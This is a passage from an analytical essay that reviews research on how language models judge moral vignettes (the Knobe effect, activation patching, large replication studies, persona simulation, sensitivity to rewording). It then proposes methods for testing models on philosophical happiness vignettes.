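Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used models that anyone can download in both base and fine-tuned versions. They took 80 short scenarios from an earlier study of people instead of using the chairman story. Half the scenarios have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, even though he knows it will kill babies, and he doesn't care. The model then rates how intentionally Bill caused the babies' deaths on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully intentional.

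Each model rated every scenario 283 times, because the earlier study had 283 participants. The researchers slightly varied the randomness of each model's choices between runs so that the answers would not all be the same. They measured the Knobe effect as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones. In the table, the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

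| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
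| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

People averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15, in a study by Zucchelli and colleagues. Only 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, so these figures are a rough guide. Only the two larger Gemma models have a bigger gap than people, although Raimondi and colleagues write that models often amplify human biases. The Llama models and Mistral have about half the human gap. The effect grows with model size in Gemma but not in Llama.

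Fine-tuning increased the gap between intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects in all six models. It also raised the ratings for helpful side effects in five of them. Mistral's average rating rose by 4.45 points for harmful side effects and by 2.84 for helpful ones. Much of the change was therefore a rise in intentionality ratings for both kinds of side effect.

The tiny gaps in the base models are harder to interpret. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both kinds of story, and the base models' averages aren't far from that, so their ratings may have had little to do with the question. Raimondi and colleagues write that fine-tuning introduces the bias, but they also suggest that it amplifies an asymmetry that base models had already learned from human writing and didn't express. The ratings are consistent with both of these very different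 accounts of where the Knobe effect comes from.

An easier pair of stories would help decide between them. Suppose Bill poisons a colleague on purpose in one story and knocks over the colleague's coffee by accident in the other. If a base model can't rate the poisoning as more intentional, we can't learn anything about morality from its failure to show the Knobe effect. If the model can, it becomes more plausible that fine-tuning introduced the effect.

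The fine-tuned models also need a control question, like the one about grammar that Cho and colleagues used, because they might give a high rating to any question about dead babies. A researcher could ask how certain it is that Bill knew what his gadget would do. Both the harmful and the helpful versions of the story state that he knew, so a higher rating for the harmful version would suggest that the model raises its ratings whenever the outcome is bad.

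### Putting one model's activations into another

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to locate the effect inside the fine-tuned models with a technique called patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, a few dozen in models of this size. For each word or part of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer uses these lists to compute changes, which it adds to them. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for what comes next, which here is the rating. Activations vary with the text, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

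A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of layers, and their activations are lists of the same length, so researchers can move activations from one model to the other. To patch layer 15, for example, they run a scenario through the base model and record its activations after layer 15. They feed these into the fine-tuned model at the same point and let its remaining layers produce a rating. After doing this for all 80 scenarios, they calculate the gap between harm and help again. They then repeat the procedure for each of the other layers.

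Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the Knobe effect is located in a small set of middle and late layers, and that patching a single layer is enough to eliminate it. They also found that the fine-tuned models' average activations differed most between harmful and helpful scenarios in those layers.

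"A single layer" is misleading, though, because the algorithm passes the base model's activations through all the later layers of the fine-tuned model. A patch at layer 15 therefore replaces the work of the first fifteen layers with the base model's. Some success is also guaranteed, since a patch after the last layer would give more or less the base model's own answers, which had almost no gap to begin with.

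The gap was already low with patches at layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma, all in the first half of the model. The later layers of the fine-tuned model evidently don't produce much of a gap when they receive the base model's activations, so fine-tuning must have changed something important in the earlier layers. This fits poorly with the idea that the effect is located in the middle and late layers.

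The paper reports only the gap after patching, not the ratings behind it, and a hybrid that gave every scenario a 5 would also have a gap of zero. To check that the hybrids still worked, the researchers ran them on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the average scores fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose from 53% to 59%. Both changes brought it closer to the base model's scores of 43% and 59%. At least in Mistral, the patch may have removed the Knobe effect by undoing much of the fine-tuning rather than by removing a moral bias in particular.

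### From intentions to happiness

If a chatbot rates Sarah the poisoner as less happy than Sarah the kind nurse, the difference could come from the human writing it was trained on or from fine-tuning. The Knobe results make fine-tuning a serious possibility, because the Knobe effect was tiny in every base model and much larger after fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore give the happiness vignettes to both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model.

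A moral effect that comes from fine-tuning could still reflect human judgment, because the people whose preferences developers use presumably show the Knobe effect themselves. But they are a small group following a company's instructions, so the effect would be poor evidence of how English speakers in general use "happy".

A base model showing no moral effect would be weak evidence too. The human Knobe effect is more than twice as large as the moral effect in the first study of *True Happiness* (d = 1.45 against 0.66). Base models that barely show the larger effect in their numerical ratings could easily fail to show the smaller one, even if their training text contained it.

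The two cases also differ in how the wrongdoing relates to the question. Readers judge whether the chairman caused the harm intentionally, but in Sarah's case they judge her own condition, which the harm to the children only helps to explain. Readers who use morality as a clue would also draw different conclusions, since harming the environment for profit suggests that the chairman was willing to do it, while poisoning children suggests that Sarah is disturbed. A model could learn to make one of these inferences without the other.

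Immorality makes people more likely to call an act intentional but less likely to call a person happy. A model that simply gave higher numbers to grimmer stories would appear to have the Knobe effect, but it would rate the poisoner as happier than the kind nurse. Researchers could detect this by giving both sets of vignettes to the same model. They would still be unable to rule out a general tendency to condemn wrongdoers, which could produce both human patterns because calling a harm intentional and denying that a murderer is happy both express disapproval.

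## What large replications on language models have found

The chairman's story is one famous vignette, and models' answers to it may not be typical. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) tested many more in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* They randomly selected ten articles published from 2015 to 2024 in each of five leading psychology and management journals, and gave the 156 scenario experiments in them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Their results are a useful baseline for how often a language model reproduces the findings of a vignette study.

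### 156 experiments on three models

Cui and colleagues asked each model to imagine it was a participant in an experiment, then gave it the original scenario and questions. They counted each answer as one participant, collected as many answers as the original study had participants, and analysed them with the same methods. They had to change the prompt in about 35% of the experiments, for example because GPT-4 had overlooked an important detail of the scenario. These changes could have inflated the success rate, but GPT-4 reproduced fewer effects in these experiments (68%) than in the others (76%).

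The results are split into main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes, such as lower happiness ratings for immoral characters. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, in *True Happiness*, stating that a character feels good almost closed the happiness gap between rich and poor lives, but closed less than half of the gap between moral and immoral ones. Cui and colleagues counted a significant human effect as reproduced if the model's effect was also significant and in the same direction.

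| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Average main effect as Cohen's d (people: about 0.54) | 1.08 | 1.93 | 1.36 |

The d values in the last row are approximate. Cui and colleagues report averages as Fisher's Z, and the conversion to d assumes a study with two equal groups.

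The third row makes the first less impressive. GPT-4's main effects were significant 80.6% of the time overall, which implies that they were significant about 85% of the time when people showed a significant effect and 68% when people didn't. A significant result from GPT-4 therefore only raised the chance that people show a significant effect from 73% to about 78%.

Cui and colleagues suggest two explanations for the extra effects. Models don't get tired or distracted, so their answers might reveal real effects that noise obscures in human data, or the extra effects might be false positives. In a human study, statistical significance is evidence about the population that the participants come from. But a hundred runs of GPT-4 are repeated samples from one system, as Wu and Dreher point out about their own models, so significance only shows that two texts lead that system to different answers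 on average. Almost any change to a text shifts a model's probabilities a little, and with enough runs even a tiny shift becomes significant.

GPT-4 did much worse on effects that involved race, reproducing 41.5% of them compared with 76.8% of other main effects. It also did worse on gender (57.8% against 74.3%). Cui and colleagues suspect that training makes models favour socially acceptable answers. Their abstract says success rates were also lower for ethics, but the results don't clearly support this. Ethical topics made no detectable difference for GPT-4, and Claude's slightly lower rate for them (76.6% against 82.7%) could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for the happiness vignettes, most of which involve wrongdoing but not race. However, Cui and colleagues left out cases where a model gave the same answer in every run, because they couldn't calculate effect sizes for them,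 and GPT-4's cases were mainly ethical scenarios.

They also looked for signs of contamination, the presence of a study's materials or results in a model's training text. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of main effects from before 2022 and 68.2% of later ones. It reproduced 73.5% of those from open-access articles and 65.1% of those from paywalled ones. Contamination would produce differences in these directions, but neither difference is statistically significant, and Claude did better on the paywalled articles. Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though these comparisons could easily miss a modest influence.

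The models' effect sizes matched the human ones only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5 overall and 0.6 for the psychology journals. Other projects have reported much closer agreement. In *LLM Simulated Data*, a workshop talk about how experimental philosophers could use simulated answers, Landes and Sytsma (2025) mention correlations as high as 0.90 in meta-analyses. (They add that most experimental philosophers aren't interested in a model's answers for their own sake, and the talk doesn't appear to have led to a published paper.) Cui and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of studies. An earlier project with correlations above 0.90 mostly used large intervention studies with straightforward effects, while their own studies came from journals that favor surprising findings.

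### Larger gaps and less variety

A model's Cohen's d can be larger than the human one because the gap between its averages is larger, its answers vary less, or both. Cui and colleagues measured the two separately. GPT-4's gaps were on average about 2.5 times as large as people's. Its standard deviations were 45% smaller, and that difference alone would multiply d by about 1.8. Claude's gaps were 3.7 times as large as people's and DeepSeek's were 3.3 times as large, and both models' standard deviations were about half the human ones.

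Because the two factors multiply, comparing their logarithms roughly shows how much each contributes. By this measure, reduced spread accounts for about 40% of the inflation in GPT-4 and about a third in the other two models. The rest comes from larger gaps, so correcting for the small spread would still leave effects that are too big.

The proportions can be very different in a single study. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, repeated an experiment from China about a fatal crash caused by either a human driver or a car's automated driving system. On a scale from 1 to 10, people blamed the system and its manufacturer slightly more than the human driver (7.92 against 7.42). GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern (9.01 against 8.30). Its gap was about 40% larger than people's, but its standardized effect size (d) was almost four times as large (0.99 against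 0.27) because its ratings varied less than half as much.

On another question, GPT-4's bias was about twice that of people when measured by d, but smaller when measured by the raw gap in ratings. Asked how far the driver or the system had caused the death, people gave ratings 0.68 points apart (d = 0.36) and GPT-4 gave ratings 0.41 points apart (d = 0.75). GPT-4's average ratings were 9.32 and 9.73, which left little room for a larger gap.

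GPT-3.5 showed no such bias in the first crash scenario, but both models showed it in a new one that was unlikely to be in their training text. The models therefore weren't just repeating published results, though whether the bias appears can depend on the model and the scenario.

The lack of variety in models' answers is also a problem in itself. Human answers vary because people have different beliefs and experiences, while most of the variation between runs of one model comes from random choices among probable words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. When Cui and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 64 effects at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the average effect size barely changed.

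### What newer models have done

Larger and newer models do better on some measures. Chen et al. (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave nine laboratory experiments from operations management to 11 models. The version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of the nine, while the version with 72 billion reproduced seven. Even the strongest models had difficulty with some experiments. None of the 11 models is recent as of 2026, so the study is better evidence about the effect of size than about what current models can do.

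*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) tested whether a researcher who replaced people with a model would reach the same conclusions. It used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and two small ones, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). In the human experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political news headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For every human rating, Hoq and Weninger gave each model a short description of the participant, the same headline and any label the participant saw.

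People rated headlines that leaned towards their own politics 0.50 points higher than headlines that leaned the other way. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and practically zero for Llama, so a researcher using Llama would have concluded that political loyalty doesn't affect how people rate headlines.

The labels affected all three models' ratings, as they did people's, but the size of the effect did not always match. The labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma's and 16.8% in Llama's. In people, the effect of the labels also depended slightly on political affiliation. This interaction was almost absent in GPT-5.2 and stronger than in people in the two small models.

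GPT-5.2's results therefore show that language models don't always inflate effects. But the study covers a single experiment, and its headlines carried labels indicating how to judge them, while the happiness vignettes include no such guidance. GPT-5.2 is also newer and presumably far larger than the other two models, so we can't tell which difference explains its better results.

#### Simulating particular people

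An obvious remedy for a lack of variety is to tell the model whom to imitate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in surveys and took part in five published experiments. The newest version of the paper, which first appeared in 2024, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each participant. In some simulations the model received only a demographic profile, including facts such as age, gender and race. In others it received the interview, the survey answers or both.

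The demographic profiles helped very little. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, simulations based on them matched the participant's answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. With interviews and surveys combined, accuracy rose to 72.8%. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their answers 79.5% of the time.

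In the five experiments, when given demographic profiles, Opus 5.5 produced effects typically 8.2 times as large as the human ones, measured by Cohen's d. With interviews and surveys combined, they were still 4.9 times as large. The model got the order of the effect sizes roughly right (r = 0.92), but five experiments are too few for much confidence in that correlation.

In one of the five studies, reading a dehumanising description of a person had no detectable effect on people's willingness to harm that person (d = 0.04). Simulations based on demographic profiles showed a significant effect (d = 0.23), and those based on surveys alone showed one in the opposite direction (d = −0.16). Simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect. Adding information about people can therefore remove a false positive or replace it with a different one.

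Reduced spread explains some of this inflation, but probably not most of it. On the General Social Survey, the standard deviation of the demographic simulations was 70% of the human figure, and for the simulations that used interviews and surveys it was 87%. If the model's answers to the experiments were narrowed by the same amount, d would have been multiplied by only about 1.4 (1/0.70) and 1.15 (1/0.87). The remaining inflation would have to come from larger differences between condition means. This is a rough estimate, because the spread could have been much narrower in the experiments than in the survey.

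The two- or threefold inflation in GPT-4's generation and the eightfold inflation in Opus 5.5 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that inflation has grown. The eightfold figure is the median of five ratios of d, while Cui and colleagues averaged several hundred effects on a different scale. A comparison within the newer study is more reliable. With demographic profiles, the older GPT-4o showed little of the narrowing in answers that Opus 5.5 did, so a stronger model can evidently give less varied answers than a weaker one.

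Several of the researchers founded or partly own companies that simulate human behaviour. Such companies benefit from the finding that detailed interviews help, but not from the finding that some inflation remains.

### When the wording stays the same but the meaning changes

Models can also agree closely with people because the questions are too easy. In earlier work on 464 moral scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed their meaning by altering only a few words, or even a single letter. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). So did GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million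 answers from psychology experiments.

For the original actions, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. For the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. These four examples show why:

| Original action, with the change in brackets | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him (to shave him) | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
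| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (rightfully convicted) | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor gets in (an elderly mosquito) | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across all 30 actions, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. It moved GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Training on millions of human answers therefore hardly helped Centaur, which did about as well as the ordinary Llama model. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to texts with similar wording but should not be expected to do so for texts with similar meaning.

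That conclusion is broader than the evidence. GPT-4o-mini did rate the cat and rat versions differently, and the rewording shifted the two Llama models' ratings about half as much as it shifted people's. All four models are old or small by 2026 standards, and a current model may well detect that a campaign is for guilty prisoners. The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76 on average, well on the ethical side, perhaps because some of them also missed the change.

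The original scenarios also make a high correlation almost inevitable. People's average ratings for them are all either clearly negative or clearly positive, so a model that only sorted the actions into good and bad would correlate very closely with people. The same would happen with happiness ratings for a set of stories in which half the characters feel wonderful and half feel terrible.

The models in the rewording study reacted too weakly to the difference between two versions, which seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding that models react too strongly. This may be because models exaggerate contrasts that are familiar from their training text and miss unfamiliar ones in familiar wording, but neither study tested this. We therefore can't assume that a model will always err in the same direction.

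### The same moral verdict with different motives

A model can also respond to every relevant detail, reach the same verdict as people and still interpret the person in the vignette differently. Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing study, in which models wrongly treated reporting fraud as a sign of wanting to help others, contains further examples. In its vignette, a physician either stays silent about a colleague's fraud or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

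The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b with 125 people who read that the fraud had just happened in their team, and with a second sample of 742 people who read that they had only heard about it later. The models' average ratings of the physician's character for the four choices had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the first sample. But a correlation across four averages is weak evidence of agreement. Llama's was 0.92, even though it rated the physician who went to a newspaper no better than the one who stayed silent (4.08 and 4.09 on a six-point scale).

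Ratings of motives differed more between people and models. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as 0.66 points more hostile towards the colleague than one who stayed silent. In three of the models the difference was reversed, and in the other two it was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.49. People seem to have seen whistleblowing as dutiful but possibly also malicious, while the models rated the whistleblower's motives more favourably.

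Wu and Dreher also found that people who saw the physician as more hostile rated the physician's moral character lower, even after the researchers accounted for the other motives and the physician's choice. This relationship was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Rescaling the models' ratings to match human averages wouldn't remove this difference, because the disagreement is about which motives the physician has and how much they matter. But many of the models' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which can make relationships between ratings look weaker than they are.

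### Expectations for the happiness vignettes

A fine-tuned model will probably rate the poisoner as less happy than the kind nurse. In the study of 156 experiments, GPT-4 was more likely to reproduce effects that were large in people. According to the regression that Cui and colleagues report, the chance of reproducing an effect is about 77% if it is as large as the one in the first study of *True Happiness* (d = 0.66) and about 93% if it is as large as the Maria effect (d = 1.6). These figures assume that the happiness vignettes resemble the scenarios in that sample, which nobody has tested. Contamination could also be a bigger problem than it was in that study, because philosophers have discussed the happiness vignettes for years.

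Models are less likely to reproduce the results that distinguish the explanations of the moral effect. One of these is the interaction between morality and stated feelings, and the three models reproduced only about half of interactions. Another is the surprising finding that people rated the white supremacist Maria as happier than the celebrity-chasing Maria. If models do better with straightforward effects than with surprising ones, as Cui and colleagues suggest, they may well get this comparison wrong. That comparison also involves race, GPT-4's weakest topic.

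In other important results, people showed no difference. One example is the experiment in which participants rated good and bad characters as feeling about equally good. A model could easily produce a significant difference here, since the three models did so in 68% to 83% of cases where people showed none. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how many scale points count as a real difference, instead of relying on statistical significance.

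Another risk is that a model overlooks a small change in wording. Whether the janitor steals to buy alcohol or concert tickets matters a great deal to the dispute between Phillips and colleagues and Kneer and Haybron, but the two versions differ by only a few words. If a model gives both versions the same ratings, alcohol may be irrelevant to its judgment of happiness, or it may have missed the change. Asking it what the janitor bought would help to show which.

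*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes statistical calibration, a method that combines simulated answers with some human ones and corrects for the differences between them. Under explicit assumptions, this can give more precise estimates of human effects at a lower cost. The method is useful for studying people, but a researcher studying how the model itself applies the word "happy" needs its uncorrected answers.

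The success rates don't measure whether a model would reproduce the distribution of human answers. In the within-subjects study, about two thirds of people gave the good and bad characters identical happiness ratings, and the other third rated them far apart. Models give less varied answers than people, so a model might lower the bad character's rating by about 0.9 points in every run. It would then match the human average almost exactly without resembling either group of people.

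## How to give the happiness vignettes to a language model

Searches of preprint servers and the web found no experiment in which a language model read about Maria, Sarah the nurse or a deceived man and judged whether that person is happy. The searches could easily have missed a student's thesis or a forum post, and they covered stories about deception and the experience machine less thoroughly than those about Maria and Sarah. The closest work uses other vignettes from experimental philosophy, and Almeida and colleagues found that models' agreement with people varied between experiments. Results on intention or rule-breaking therefore can't substitute for results on happiness. Nobody appears to have carried out the design proposed below.

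### Choosing the stories

Phillips and colleagues put the vignettes, data and analysis code from their 2017 studies on GitHub, so a researcher can use the exact wording and compare a model's answers with individual human answers, not just the averages. Sarah's vignette is the best one to start with because its two versions differ only in the last two sentences. The vignette about Garrett, who abuses his niece, can come later, since many models may refuse to answer questions about it.

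*Love and Happiness*, by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, gives the full text of two versions of Maria's life, one as a devoted mother and the other as a would-be celebrity who ends almost every night drunk or on drugs. Only the celebrity version has an extra sentence at the end, in which Maria tells her best friend how good she feels and the confused friend asks what she is talking about. A reader could take this as a hint that Maria is deceiving herself, so the researcher should delete the sentence or add it to both versions before giving the vignettes to a model.

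Neither version states that Maria rarely feels bad, so a model asked to mark "rarely experiences negative emotions" true or false, as participants did for Sarah, would have to guess. A researcher can add the missing statement, but would then need new human ratings because the story has changed slightly.

New human ratings would be useful anyway. People rated the mother's happiness 6.4 on average (standard deviation 0.70) and the celebrity-chaser's 3.5 (standard deviation 2.46), which gives the d of 1.6 that later papers cite. But only 20 people rated Maria's happiness, so the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6, and a model with a d of 0.8 would not clearly differ from people.

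The 2017 materials already include two sets of control stories. In some vignettes from the fourth study, the characters feel bad most of the time. Described mood changed people's happiness ratings in that study by d = 3.8, about twelve times the effect of morality (d = 0.33). If a model doesn't rate a miserable Sarah far below a cheerful one, it isn't using the scale properly, and there is little point in analysing its ratings of the poisoner. In the fifth study, some characters are poor or have terrible jobs but feel great. People rated them almost as happy as their luckier counterparts, so a model that rates them much lower is probably reacting to grim details in general.

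### Asking the questions

As in the 2017 study, the happiness rating should come before the three true-or-false questions about Sarah's feelings. A model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers, so a model that has just marked "feels good" true may give a high happiness rating because that rating is consistent with its earlier answer.

In the between-subjects version, the researcher should start a new conversation for every answer, switch off any memory feature and add no instructions about how to behave. In the within-subjects version, half of the conversations should start with the poisoner. Kneer and Haybron describe the original participants as answering after each story, so the model should rate one Sarah before it reads about the other. It is also worth running a variant in which the model reads both stories before rating either. If the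 gap between the two ratings differs across these procedures, the model's earlier rating is influencing its later one.

The correct answer to all three true-or-false questions is "true", so a model that agrees with everything passes. This weakness matters more for models than for people. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found similar behavior when he gave four OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" even to a version that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". Adding a few false statements, such as "Sarah often feels lonely", would expose a model that always agrees.

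The researcher should report the results both with and without the conversations in which the model fails this check. Suppose a model denies that Sarah feels good in 30% of the conversations about the poisoner and in none of those about the kind nurse. Excluding the conversations that fail would hide a finding about which feelings the model attributes to wrongdoers.

After a model has given all its ratings, the researcher can ask it to explain them, as human participants explained theirs in the within-subjects form. But the model's explanation is weak evidence of why it gave those ratings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites several experiments in which models' explanations left out details that had systematically changed their answers.

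### Changing the wording but not the question

Giving a vignette in only one wording isn't enough, because the wording can change the model's answer. Himmelreich repeated an earlier study's prompt, which mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time. It answered "yes" every time when the prompt described the situation in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its responses to the original prompt, so the low figure didn't come from moral objections to pulling the lever.

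Even trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on GPT models in which replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of their moral preferences. Newer models may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models ten moral scenarios in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict on at least nine of the ten. But these were yes-or-no verdicts, which can stay the same even when a rating on a seven-point scale would move by a point.

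These four wordings would make a reasonable minimum for Sarah:

| Statement or question | Scale | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah is happy | 1 = completely disagree, 7 = completely agree | Matches the 2017 data |
| Sarah is happy | 1 = completely agree, 7 = completely disagree | Detects a preference for high or low numbers |
| Do you think Sarah is happy? | 1 = no, 7 = yes | Matches the Maria experiment |
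| Sarah isn't happy | 1 = completely disagree, 7 = completely agree | Detects a tendency to agree |

The researcher subtracts the ratings in the second and fourth rows from 8, so that a high number always means a happy Sarah. Lin mentions models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts, and the fourth row would show whether a model does the same here. That row has to say "isn't happy" rather than "unhappy", because in the 2014 experiments about Mark, his morals affected how much people agreed that he wasn't happy but had no detectable effect on how much they agreed that he was unhappy.

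Some tempting rewordings change the question. "Is Sarah truly happy?" may lead the model to read "happy" in a deeper sense. "Would most people call Sarah happy?" calls for a prediction about people, which a model could make from the published results. Himmelreich's test also uses two questions that differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini almost never told the user to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but in 92% of its answers it called doing so permissible. These two answers don't contradict each other, though Himmelreich is unsure how to interpret the model's behavior, and it may just be erratic.

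Researchers should record refusals separately from ratings and report how often each version of the story leads to one. If a model declines to rate the poisoner in a third of the conversations, counting those refusals as ratings of 1 would create a large moral effect, and dropping them would leave an unrepresentative set of answers.

Results can also depend on the date of testing. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the same prompt on two occasions, nine days apart, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the model's version number hadn't changed. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the systems around the model, such as its safety filters. If a researcher tested the kind nurse one week and the poisoner the next, a change like this could be mistaken for an effect of the character's morality. Alternating between the two stories within each session prevents that. Repeating the experiment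 some weeks later shows how stable the results are. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that identifies the configuration used. Running a downloaded model on the researcher's own computers mostly avoids the problem.

Himmelreich also recommends registering the plan in advance. With this many wordings, a researcher who expects a moral effect can probably find one that produces it.

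### Reasoning mode

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Madur compared the two settings in five models on 100 moral scenarios. Switching reasoning on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of those changes are probably noise, since a model's three answers to a scenario under the same setting disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The models' stated ethical theory changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

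Reasoning may increase agreement more in contested cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when the models reasoned. Madur warns that this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if it were, some of the rise could be regression to the mean, because he selected those scenarios for their low agreement.

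The reasoning setting also works differently in different models. Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, and Gemini's lowest setting didn't switch reasoning off completely. Researchers should therefore compare each model's happiness ratings at different settings, not rank models by how much reasoning changes their ratings.

Reasoning at length also gives a model room to bring up Aristotle, or the study Sarah's story comes from, before it chooses a number. Where the developer shows the reasoning, the researcher should save it and count how often the model mentions either one.

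### Base models and scale probabilities

A base model only continues text, so the researcher has to write a document in which a rating comes next, such as a participant's questionnaire that stops just before the number. The fine-tuned version should get the same document as well as the ordinary chat question, because otherwise a difference between the two models could come from the format. A few completed items can help a base model follow the scale, but the numbers in them may influence its next answer. These items should be about unrelated topics, such as someone's commute, and their numbers should vary between runs.

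Where the software gives access to a model's probabilities, the researcher doesn't need to collect ratings one at a time. The average rating follows directly from the probabilities of the digits from 1 to 7 at the point where the rating belongs:

average rating = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 7 × p₇) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

Here p₁ is the probability of the digit 1, and so on. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.10, 5 0.30, 6 0.40 and 7 0.20, its average rating is 5.7. The denominator, which is the total probability of the seven digits, is also worth reporting. If it is only 0.2, the model was probably about to write something other than a rating, so the average means little.

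Recording the probability of each rating can reveal effects that don't show up in single answers. Suppose the most probable rating is 6 for both versions of Sarah, but its probability is 0.90 for the kind nurse and 0.55 for the poisoner, with most of the difference going to 4 and 5. A researcher who always took the most probable answer would record no moral effect.

Reading the probabilities of a model's possible answers works less well with reasoning switched on, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model has just written. The researcher would have to generate many pieces of reasoning and average the probabilities across them. Some companies also reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely continuations, or of none.

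### Contamination

The happiness vignettes may be in a model's training text. The 2017 materials and data are public, Sarah's full story also appears in Kneer and Haybron's draft, and later papers describe the finding. If so, a low rating for the poisoner could come from an article about how people use the word "happy" rather than from ordinary uses of the word.

Few researchers have dealt with this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which used new scenarios.

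#### Writing new stories

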